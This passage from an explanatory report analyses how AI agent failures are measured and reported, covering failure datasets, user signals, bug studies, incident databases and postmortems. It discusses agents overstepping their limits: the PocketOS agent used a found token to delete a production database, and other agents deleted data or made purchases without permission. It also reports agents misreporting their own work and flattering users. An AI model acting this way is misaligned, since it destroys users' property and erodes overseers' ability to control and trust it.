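Hindsight may partly explain why the annotators placed the errors early in the runs. They worked backwards from a known failure, and nobody replayed a run to test whether correcting step 7 would have saved it. The study also left out runs that crashed or didn't finish, and some of these may have gone wrong late, after hours of sound work.

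In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Agents also responded to warning signs more often in successful runs than in failed ones (92% against 37%). *Failure as a Process* suggests that harnesses should encourage agents to stop and reconsider when such signs appear. That's sensible, but the comparison can't show that it would work, because an agent that recovers from an error will nearly always have responded to some sign of it.

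### The public datasets compared

The main datasets differ in what they label and in how far anyone has checked the labels:

| Dataset | Source of the runs | Size | Failures | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Research questions, multi-agent systems | 184 | Natural | Agent, decisive step, reason | Experts settled differences by discussion |
| AgentRx | Customer service, cloud incidents, older datasets | 170 | Natural | All failures, first unrecoverable one, its type | Kappa 0.89 on 30 runs |
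| *Failure as a Process* | Terminal-Bench | 1,794, of which 1,184 failed | Natural | Decisive error, lock-in, first sign, cause | Weighted kappa at least 0.94 for the three moments, 0.83 for cause |
| TraceElephant | Three agent systems | 218 | Natural | Agent, decisive step | – |
| AFTraj (test set) | Coding, mathematics, tool use | 163 failures | 108 planted, 55 natural | First faulty step | – |
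| AgenTracer's data | Six multi-agent systems | Over 2,000 | Both | Agent, decisive step | Replay replaces annotators |
| Who&When Pro (text) | 16 benchmarks, eight harnesses | 6,257 | Planted | Agent, decisive step, type | The planted step is the label |

The agreement figures aren't directly comparable. AgentRx's kappa covers fewer than a fifth of its runs, and the researchers present it mainly as evidence that their failure types are clear. *Failure as a Process* uses a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when annotators choose nearby steps. Its annotators also shared a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have raised their agreement. About 71% of its runs came from an earlier project, CodeTracer, whose annotators reached a kappa of only 0.73 on the critical step. That is some reason for caution, though annotators in the two projects may not have been asked quite the same question.

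The datasets also overlap. More than half of AgentRx's runs come from Who&When or from MAST's dataset, so good results on both Who&When and AgentRx partly reflect the same runs.

Nearly all the runs in these datasets come from benchmarks. *CatchBench* (2026) lists another collection, AgentErrorBench, with 200 annotated failures from benchmarks of household tasks, research questions and online shopping. The main exception is AgentRx's 42 cloud incidents. A benchmark provides a pass or fail result, which is needed to tell whether a correction saved the run. Everyday coding sessions such as those in SWE-chat rarely have such a result, and the user may change the goal halfway through. The datasets therefore contain little about failures that depend on what a user meant.

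Datasets of natural failures also go out of date. The generated systems in Who&When use an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and AgentRx's customer-service runs also use a version of GPT-4o. The seven models in *Failure as a Process* include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are newer but no longer current. New runs are easy to collect, but an expert still needs 20 minutes or more to label each one.

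A dataset's age matters most for methods trained on its labels. When Duan and colleagues tested RecordRoute on harnesses it hadn't seen in training, its accuracy on Who&When Pro fell from 90.9% to 49.0%, about the same as always blaming the last step.

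## What users' behaviour reveals

Nobody grades most everyday sessions, but even users who never complain may stop the agent, repeat a request or discard its work, and a product can count these actions. Each can be a sign of failure but can also have an innocent explanation. In the table, a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response.

| Signal | How to compute it | Failure it suggests | Innocent explanation |
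|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | Share of turns that the user stops before the agent finishes | The agent is doing the wrong thing or is stuck | The user has seen enough to continue alone |
| Pushback | Share of user messages that correct, reject or report a failure in the agent's work | The agent misread the request or broke something | The user has changed their mind |
| Retry or rephrasing | Share of messages that closely resemble the user's previous one | The first attempt missed the point | The user wants the same job done on another file |
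| Undo | Share of the agent's edits that the user reverts | The change was unwanted or harmful | The user was trying out an option |
| Code deleted before commit | Share of the agent's lines that are missing from the commit | The code was wrong or unnecessary | The code was a temporary test |
| Abandoned session | Share of sessions with no commit and no message for a day after the agent's last turn | The user gave up | The user got an answer and left |
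| Handover to a person | Share of conversations that the agent passes to staff | The agent couldn't solve the problem | Company policy requires it |

Some signals are easier to count than others. Claude Code writes a marker into its log when a user interrupts, so a text search can count interruptions. Someone has to decide how similar two messages must be to count as a retry, and how long a user must be silent before a session counts as abandoned. Labelling pushback takes a person or a model judge.

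One failure can also trigger several signals. In a session that Baumann and colleagues reproduce, a user asked the agent to update a project's README file, but it started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Adding up the interruption and the repeated request would count this failure twice.

### Real sessions and their commits

Researchers can compute several of these signals for coding agents from the SWE-chat dataset. Baumann and colleagues collect it from developers who chose to install a logging tool from the company Entire. The tool saves the transcript of each session on a separate branch of the project and links it to a commit. The team's program searches GitHub for public projects that use the tool and adds their logs to the dataset if the licence allows redistribution.

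The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories and 589 users. The sample leans towards early adopters of a new tool and includes no private company code. About 16% of the sessions come from the repository of Entire, which builds the logging tool. If a developer abandons everything the agent produced, the log never reaches GitHub, so the data makes agents look more successful than they are.

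The researchers took interruptions directly from the logs. To find pushback, they had a model read each user message together with the conversation before it and label it a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these. Two annotators agreed on 88.9% of 90 messages, a kappa of 0.83. The researchers then tested a range of models on 100 messages with settled human labels. They chose Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, because it was much cheaper than GPT-5.4 for a task that requires reading whole transcripts. It picked the right category for 67 messages and correctly judged whether a message was pushback in 79 cases, compared with 74 and 83 for GPT-5.4.

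In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%. The interruption figure is fairly reliable, but the pushback figure depends on a judge that misclassified 21% of messages. If all those errors ran in one direction, the true share could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The errors probably cancel out in part, but nobody can correct the figure without separate rates for false alarms and misses.

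The definition of pushback is also broad. Corrections include changes of requirements halfway through a task, even when the agent has done nothing wrong. One example in the judge's instructions is "on second thought, skip the tests". In doubtful cases, the judge is told to lean towards pushback if the message contains words such as "wrong" or "broken". Tang and colleagues used some of the same sessions but counted only breakdowns in the agent's work, and they found about 5 episodes per 100 user messages at the command line. One of their episodes can cover several messages, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

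Pushback also varies with the type of work. Baumann and colleagues clustered the users' messages by topic and found the highest rates, 74%, in work on user interfaces and in debugging version-control data. Developers often can't say how a page should look until they have seen a version of it, so much of the pushback on interfaces may be ordinary design work.

The dataset's success scores can't show whether pushback indicates failure, because the model that assigns them is instructed to lower a session's score when the user had to correct the agent or left abruptly. The researchers read the 50 lowest-rated sessions in the first release and found that users had interrupted many of them before the agent produced anything useful. The two human annotators agreed only moderately on success, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical ratings) of 0.50 out of a maximum of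 1.

### Code survival and coding efficiency

What developers do with an agent's code is harder evidence than a judge's label. To measure it, Baumann and colleagues replay every edit the agent made, in order, and tag each line as the agent's or as part of the original file. They then compare the result with the version that the developer committed and compute two rates:

coding efficiency = agent's lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

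code survival rate = agent's lines in the commit / agent's lines remaining when it finished

Lines that the agent wrote and later replaced itself count as waste in coding efficiency but are excluded from the survival rate, which is why the two measures differ.

Suppose the shop's developer asks for discount codes. The agent writes 120 lines, she objects to part of them, and it replaces 30 lines with 30 new ones. It has now written 150 lines, of which 120 remain. Before committing, she deletes 20 and rewrites 10, so 90 of the agent's lines survive. Small changes to this session move the two rates a long way:

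| Session | Written | Remaining | Committed | Efficiency | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 150 | 120 | 90 | 60% | 75% |
| The agent also rewrites the whole feature once | 270 | 120 | 90 | 33% | 75% |
| The developer also renames a variable on 30 of the surviving lines | 150 | 120 | 60 | 40% | 50% |
| The developer commits everything unread | 150 | 120 | 120 | 80% | 100% |

The third session shows a weakness of comparing line by line. If a developer changes one word, the whole line counts as changed, even though most of the agent's work remains. Moving code to another file has a similar effect. This may not matter much for deletions. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 cases in which a developer had deleted an agent's code, and in 92 nothing like it reappeared in the commit.

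The fourth session is the more serious problem because the developer who checks least produces the best score. The shop's original run would also score 100% on both measures because the developer committed the migration before objecting to it.

### Why the figure rose from 44% to 59%

The first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, covered about 6,000 sessions, with a coding efficiency of 44.3% and a survival rate of 50.3%. Its abstract confused the two measures, stating that just 44% of agent-produced code survives into commits. In the September version, efficiency is 59.4% and survival is 65.4%. Anyone comparing the releases therefore has to check which measure each figure refers to, because comparing April's efficiency with September's survival would show a rise of 21 points instead of 15.

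The paper's appendix lists changes to the dataset between the two versions but gives no cause for the rise. The number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions that used Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%. New developers, projects and agents could have raised the average even if nothing changed for the original users.

According to the appendix, the share of "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent writes at least 99% of the committed lines, also rose, from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. In the April data, efficiency was 59.0% in those sessions and 38.2% in collaborative ones, where the developer wrote more of the code. A shift towards vibe coding would therefore raise the average, but it can't explain the whole increase, because at April's rates even a dataset made up entirely of vibe coding would have reached only 59.0%. Efficiency must also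 have risen within at least one of the two groups.

The survival rate rose as much as efficiency, so the increase in efficiency comes mainly from developers keeping more of the code agents left them, rather than from agents rewriting less of their own code. Developers may have kept more because the code was better or because they checked it less. Interruptions and pushback stayed roughly stable from January to September, which is some evidence against a large improvement in the agents, though developers may also have given them harder tasks. Comparing only the repositories that appear in both releases would remove some of these uncertainties.

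### Experienced users interrupt more

A vendor can observe far more sessions than volunteers publish. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions in late 2025 and early 2026, from Claude Code and from the API that other companies use to build agents. Only the Claude Code data can show how users respond over a session, because Anthropic can't reliably link API requests to one another.

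By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can approve all actions in advance. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 did it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Newcomers who check each action beforehand have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks. People who stay for hundreds of sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

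A product's interruption rate can rise without its agent getting worse, because the mix of users can change. If newcomers interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users 9%, the overall rate is 5.8% when newcomers account for 80% of turns and 8.2% when they account for 20%. That is an increase of about 40%, although neither group has changed its behaviour.

The reasons for interrupting are mixed as well. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions:

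| Reason for the interruption | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step, such as testing, themselves | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The last three reasons, together 19% of interruptions, aren't signs that the agent failed. The first reason is ambiguous, because the agent may have overlooked the context or the user may never have provided it. Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying sessions to check Claude's classifications.

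SWE-chat offers another innocent explanation for interruptions. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent drafts a plan before changing any files. The step that ends this mode makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. The agent has not yet acted on the plan at that point, and a developer who interrupts may just be revising it carefully.

Interventions can still track quality when the users stay much the same. Among Anthropic's own employees, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded, so this is not independent confirmation, but both measures moved in the expected direction.

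### How often agents stop to ask

An agent can also stop to ask the user a question, which may prevent a failure. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for credentials or access (12%) and to get approval (11%).

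In SWE-chat's first release, by contrast, users interrupted about 5% of turns, while Claude Code stopped to ask in only 1.4%. In the September version, agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. Both rates are higher than Claude Code's in the first release, but they may include other agents.

The difference most likely comes from how stops were counted. Baumann and colleagues illustrate a stop with a call to a special tool that presents the user with options, and they appear to count only such calls. If an agent ends its message with a question instead, the log shows an ordinary end of turn. Anthropic had Claude read completed turns and work out why the agent had stopped, which can also catch questions in plain text.

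The users differ too. Most SWE-chat users give precise technical instructions, which leave the agent less to ask about. If the agent asks a question and the developer never returns, the session may also produce no commit, and so no public log. The two datasets also cover different months, during which both the models and Claude Code changed. Applying both definitions to the same sessions would show how much of the gap comes from the different definitions.

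### Accepted code can still be bad

If users keep an agent's code, the obvious conclusion is that it was good. The April data from SWE-chat give reason for doubt. Developers kept a larger share of the agent's lines in vibe coding than in collaborative sessions, but the committed code contained more apparent security flaws. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, on each project before and after every commit:

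| Who wrote the committed code | Flaws introduced per 1,000 lines | Flaws removed per 1,000 lines | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Human and agent together | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Agent, at least 99% | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Vibe coding introduced about five times as many flaws per line as collaboration, or four times as many after subtracting the flaws it removed. Semgrep flags patterns that may be harmless in context, and in the September version two of its rules account for nearly half of the flaws introduced. The projects may also differ in ways that affect security. Still, judging by acceptance rates alone would have put vibe coding first and missed a problem that a simple automatic check could find.

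### Failures that draw no reaction

All these signals miss failures that users don't react to. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimates how common such failures are in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. They were chatting with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now old models, rather than working with agents.

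The researchers sampled 100,000 conversations in English and had models label them in two stages. Three models first tagged each turn for 63 signals, such as a user expressing frustration or the chatbot acknowledging a correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then received a short report of these tags, but not the conversation, and decided whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had given any overt sign of one.

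It found a failure in 63% of the conversations. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, 12% were visible and 9% were a mixture. The most common invisible type was the "walkaway", where the user leaves with the problem unsolved and says nothing. Others were answers to a question the user hadn't asked, and confident errors that the user accepted.

The 79% figure is too high to apply to agents directly. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user wrote only one message, so they had no opportunity to react within the conversation. In conversations with several turns, 50% of failures were invisible. Among the ten most common subjects, software development was the most strongly associated with visible failures, and there users can run the code and see that it doesn't work. Coding agents may therefore have a smaller share of invisible failures than chatbots.

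The labels also need more checking. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each judged whether and how a conversation had failed, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.84 when both read the reports but only 0.62 when both read the conversations. Sharing a report makes agreement easier, and any error in it affects both models' labels. Walkaways are especially hard to judge, because a user who got what they needed may also leave without saying anything.

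Potts and Sudhof tested whether newer models have the same problem by having four of them, including GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the original single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the vast majority of the remaining failures were invisible. The lower failure rate is informative, but the persistence of invisible failures isn't, because no user saw the new answers or could have objected to them.

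### Whose failures become visible

Some users are much more likely to react than others. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 27,000 conversations from 2023 to 2025. They removed two large groups of near-identical prompts, which left 20,969 conversations, and compared failures at four levels of skill. The highest and lowest levels differed sharply:

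| | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of those failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
| Share that were invisible | 22.1% | 85.6% |
| Visible failures per 100 conversations | 38 | 3 |

Skilled users attempted more complex tasks, which probably explains part of their higher failure rate. But counting only visible failures exaggerates the difference. Skilled users had about thirteen times as many conversations with a visible failure as less skilled users, but less than three times as many with any failure.

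The comparison is partly circular. Sonnet 4.5 rated skill from the same conversations, and it counted refining the answer over several turns as a sign of skill and accepting answers passively as a sign of its absence, so users who react will tend to rank as skilled. Potts and Sudhof still found a link between skill and visibility after controlling for conversation length and task difficulty, but these controls don't remove the overlap in the definitions. Anthropic measured experience by counting past sessions, which avoids the overlap, and found a similar pattern, with people who had more sessions interrupting more often.

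If a team decides what to fix by counting users' visible reactions, it will mostly learn about the problems of its most attentive users. To find other problems, it would have to read a random sample of the sessions in which nobody objected.

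## User reports and incident databases

Users can also report a failure by pressing a feedback button, opening a support ticket, filing an issue on GitHub or posting about it online. A journalist may then write an article about the post, and the article may become an entry in a public database. Few reports go through every stage, and those that do tend to lose evidence along the way.

| Stage | What the reader gets | What usually gets lost |
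|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | A rating or comment, often linked to the vendor's logs | What the user wanted, and what happened after the run |
| Support ticket | The user's own account, perhaps with screenshots | The link to the logs, unless the user supplies it |
| GitHub issue | Version, error messages, steps to reproduce the problem | Private code and most of the conversation |
| Forum or social media post | A story with a few quotations | Versions, settings, steps to reproduce |
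| Press story | A summary of the post, perhaps with a company's reply | Technical detail, and often later corrections |
| Database entry | A few sentences and some labels | Whatever the press left out |

User reports are most useful for diagnosis when they go directly to the developer, which can check them against its own logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that users who send feedback to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which the company can use to find the right logs. But outsiders can't study reports that stay inside a company, so researchers have turned to issue trackers and forums.

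### What people report on GitHub and Reddit

For *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), Zhang, Dai and colleagues collected bug reports on three coding agents, using only reports closed by 12 December 2025. They removed duplicates and reports about obsolete versions or problems that users had caused themselves. Two researchers made these decisions independently, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.82.

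| Tool | All issues | Closed bug reports | Reports studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,804 | 3,536 | 2,343 |
| Codex | 3,883 | 1,897 | 1,192 |
| Gemini CLI | 7,988 | 618 | 329 |
| Total | 26,675 | 6,051 | 3,864 |

The researchers built their categories from 600 of these reports and then labelled the rest. In 67% of the reports, a core function didn't work, such as an edit that never reached the file. Errors in APIs, integration or configuration caused 37.3% of the bugs. The trackers therefore mostly document faults in the harness. Zhang and colleagues add that users rarely report the model's own mistakes, but the study's definition of a bug partly explains this, since it includes a wrong answer only if the tool gives it consistently. Removing duplicate reports also discards a rough measure of how many people each bug affected.

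*Babysitting AI Agents* catalogues failures reported on Reddit, using 163,487 posts written in eight communities between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers drew up an initial list of failure categories from 120 posts, then had GPT-5.1 search larger samples for missing categories. This added six, for a total of 23. GPT-5.1 then labelled every post and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them (under 3%). The most common failures were continuing without making progress (15.4%), breaking an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected plan (11.5%) and misreporting what the agent had done (10.3%).

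On 95 posts that two people had also labelled, the classifier had an average precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.66. The true recall is probably lower, because 70 of the 95 came from posts the classifier had already tagged.

The GitHub study mostly excludes model errors, while the Reddit study excludes outages and simple failures of ability, such as not solving a coding problem. A single case of an agent writing faulty code may therefore appear in neither study, although Tang and colleagues found many such cases in coding sessions.

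The number of posts about a failure is also a poor guide to how often users experience it. The Reddit researchers showed descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users and ranked the failures by how many had experienced each one. This ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03). Excessive flattery or apology, for example, made up only 1.3% of the failures on Reddit, but 13 of the 16 users asked about it had experienced it. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the true correlation could still be moderate. Trends can also differ between sources. The share of Reddit failures that involved ignoring instructions or plans fell from 31.43% to 20.65% over the 18 months, whereas broken constraints made up a growing share of Tang and colleagues' episodes.

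### PocketOS: reading a single report

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental companies. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a code editor made by Anysphere. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The post had 6 million views by 28 April, according to NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026).

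In Crane's account, the agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that authorises requests, and found one in an unrelated file. With that token, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, in nine seconds.

Railway replied a few days later in a blog post (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Some of Crane's claims hold up better than others:

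| Crane's claim | Records that would settle it | Railway's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the volume with one API call | The agent's trace and Railway's request log | Confirms it |
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | The user's messages and Cursor's approval settings | Agrees, without publishing a trace |
| The API asked for no confirmation | Railway's code or documentation | Confirms it; the dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the API did not |
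| Railway's tokens cannot be restricted to one environment | The token settings available that day | Disputes it, but concedes that the right choice wasn't obvious |
| The recent backups were gone | Railway's storage records | Contradicts it; Railway recovered the data |

Crane published the deletion command but not the full trace, so readers can't check what he asked the agent to do, whether Cursor requested approval, or what the agent had seen before it chose the volume. His statement about the backups was probably honest. When he wrote it, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

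Railway also had a stake in how people understood the case. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* (Abdelwahab), an earlier company post, had promoted a 48-hour grace period for deletions, but this didn't cover the API call that the agent used. Railway has since extended the grace period to the API.

Critics blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane replied, according to Information Age. Both sides have a point, since he had left the token where the agent could read it but hadn't handed it over. In a thread on Railway's forum (sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*), one reply made the same criticism of the stored token, and another asked for tokens with narrower permissions.

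### Why the "confession" is not evidence of cause

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane treated this reply as an admission, and it became the most quoted part of the story.

But a language model answers such a question by generating text that fits the conversation so far, not by looking up a stored record of why it chose the earlier command. The conversation presumably included the rules, the command and the news that something had gone badly wrong, which is enough for the model to produce an apology whatever led to the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warned readers to be cautious because some details came from the chatbot itself.

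Parts of the text can still be checked against the trace, which would show whether anyone had requested a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. The claim that the agent expected the deletion to affect only staging is harder to check because it concerns the cause. Reasoning that the model wrote before the command would be better evidence than the text, though Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its output. A stronger test would be to replay the run several times from just before the deletion, with and without a clear label marking the volume as production.

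The confession also overstates the agent's guilt on at least one point. The safety rule it quotes prohibits destructive git commands, which act on a project's version history. The agent deleted a storage volume through an API, which is arguably worse but isn't a git command. If that was the rule's exact wording, broadening it would be a useful fix, but a reader told only that the agent had broken every rule wouldn't think to do so.

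### How two databases recorded the case

The AI Incident Database groups press articles and other documents, which it calls reports, under a single incident. Its *Incident 1469* (2026), which covers PocketOS, first had one report and later had three, so new coverage did not create a new incident. Editors also group "variants", which are similar cases with the same causes, harms and AI system, under the first incident. Variants do not need press coverage.

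The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software collects news articles automatically, groups those about the same event and classifies the result. An incident has caused harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to it. For OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a model wrote both the summary and the reason for the classification. The two entries differ in several ways:

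| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 April, the day of the deletion | 27 April |
| Who wrote it | A named editor; software added the risk labels | A model |
| Explanation | The agent used a token with broad access | The agent misinterpreted a routine task |
| Recovery | Railway helped recover data | Not mentioned |
| Industry | Car rental | Real estate; IT hosting |
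| Classification | Lack of capability or robustness; unintentional | Incident, with harm to property and communities |

The human-edited entry is better here. It uses words such as "reportedly" and links to Crane's post. The OECD entry describes a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had waited for an answer about recovery. Someone searching the monitor for agent failures in car rental might not find the case.

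Neither entry adds much evidence to what the press had reported. At least two of the three articles in the AI Incident Database are explicitly about Crane's post, so the three aren't independent sources. Press accounts can also introduce errors. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) described Cursor as operated by Anthropic, and *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) described the Railway token as a key to Amazon's cloud service. But companies sometimes supply their own accounts. Three of the twelve reports in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026), on the intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, are company responses.

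Press attention also helps determine which failures get an entry. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites several cases from AIAAIC, a third database, including an agent that bought eggs without permission and another that mismanaged a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. Neither did much harm, but the second happened in a newsroom, where it was likely to get press coverage.

Similar cases are also difficult to find. The AI Incident Database suggests related incidents by comparing their text, and for the PocketOS incident it suggested one in which a security robot fell into a fountain. A more useful match would have been the July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a production database despite instructions not to change anything.

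That case is in a newer catalogue specifically for agent incidents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and existing databases. They found 602 candidates and had 487 records after merging duplicates. Each record must include a source and an exact quotation, and has fields for the agent's role, autonomy and tools. The registry separates real harm from demonstrations by researchers.

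A generative AI agent had acted in 336 of the records, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. That share depends on which sources the registry includes, so it doesn't measure the risk of using an agent. One website supplied 75 of the 336 records but none of the harmful cases, and excluding the ten largest sources raises the share to 40%. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend using the registry to find cases and to check which kinds of failure a test omits, but not to estimate failure rates.

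### What a useful report would contain

Ezell and colleagues want reports to include enough evidence to test competing explanations. They ask for three kinds of information, but would let developers withhold sensitive material unless an investigator requests it.

| Information | Available for PocketOS | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: prompts, reasoning, actions, tool results | The deletion command and the later confession | The request, the steps before the deletion, any approvals |
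| System documentation: exact versions, settings, recent changes | The names of the model and editor | Cursor's version and settings; the complete rules |
| Tool information: permissions, errors, state before and after | The token's permissions and how the API handled deletions | Whether staging and production shared the volume |

Tool information is the most complete because Railway published much of it.

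Ezell and colleagues divide possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding (roughly, the harness). Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, and the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

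For PocketOS, a possible system factor is that Cursor's safeguards didn't stop the command. The contextual factors are clearer, as the agent could read a token with access to the whole account and the API deleted data immediately. The cognitive error is the least certain. The agent may never have checked which environment the volume belonged to, which would be an error of observation, or it may have seen that the volume was in production and deleted it anyway, which would be an error of decision. The public record isn't enough to determine which happened, though the agent's trace probably would be.

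Some repairs can be made without knowing which error the agent made. Railway's 48-hour delay protects customers in either case. Cursor and Anthropic need the trace more, because clearer information about environments might correct a misunderstanding but wouldn't stop an agent that already knew what it was deleting.

### What the law requires

The public databases are voluntary, but some developers have a legal duty to report incidents to governments. The main rules as of October 2026 are:

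| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses, such as hiring, or in regulated products | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most serious disruption | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
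| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The high-risk dates reflect a postponement that took effect in July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York date.

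The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Ezell and colleagues point out that a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but did not explain how to do the analysis.

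California's law covers "critical safety incidents", which include deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer also counts if the deception materially increases such a risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's law takes a similar approach. Members of the public can also submit reports in California, but the state's public-records law doesn't give others access to them, so a reported incident may never reach a public database.

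On the public evidence, the PocketOS case meets none of these thresholds. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Coding agents aren't among the EU's listed high-risk uses, and a data loss reversed within days would be a weak example of serious harm to property. The case could still count as an incident under the OECD monitor's definition, which doesn't require harm to property to be serious.

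Most everyday failures fall much further short of these thresholds. The four most common kinds in the Reddit study (running without progress, breaking instructions, departing from the plan and misreporting work) make up half of the failures it found, and they usually waste users' time or money rather than injure anyone. The shop's developer has no regulator to tell about the price column, and her report will reach other people only if the vendor acts on it or she publishes it herself.

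## What vendors' postmortems disclose

A vendor that investigates a failure can search logs that its users never see, and it may publish the results as a postmortem. Vendors decide what goes into these accounts, so comparing them means looking for the same details in each: who first noticed the failure, how long the vendor took to find out and then to tell the public, what cause it gave, how many people or systems the failure affected, whether the vendor released raw evidence, and whether anyone outside the company checked the account.

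### Failures that users noticed first

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. He posted about it as it happened, so the public learned of the deletion about as early as Replit did. The agent told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he later restored it himself. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the platform would keep development and production databases apart. That remedy suggests that the lack of separation contributed to the deletion, but most of what outsiders know about the run comes from Lemkin's posts.

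A month later, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. On 17 September, in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic blamed three bugs in its infrastructure, the first of which began on 5 August. At its worst, that bug sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline, and the complaints were hard to interpret because the bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware. Some users always think a model has got worse, so a vendor has to know the usual level of complaints before it can spot a rise. In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar account of complaints about Claude Code. Users had again noticed the problem before internal tests showed it, but this time the faults came from changes to the software around the model.

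Sometimes the vendor disputes that an agent failed. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* linked an outage at Amazon's cloud business to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon blamed a person who had set the access permissions wrongly. Both explanations could be true, as in the PocketOS case, because an agent still chooses among the actions its permissions allow. Only the agent's trace could show how much each contributed.

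### How OpenAI found out about Hugging Face

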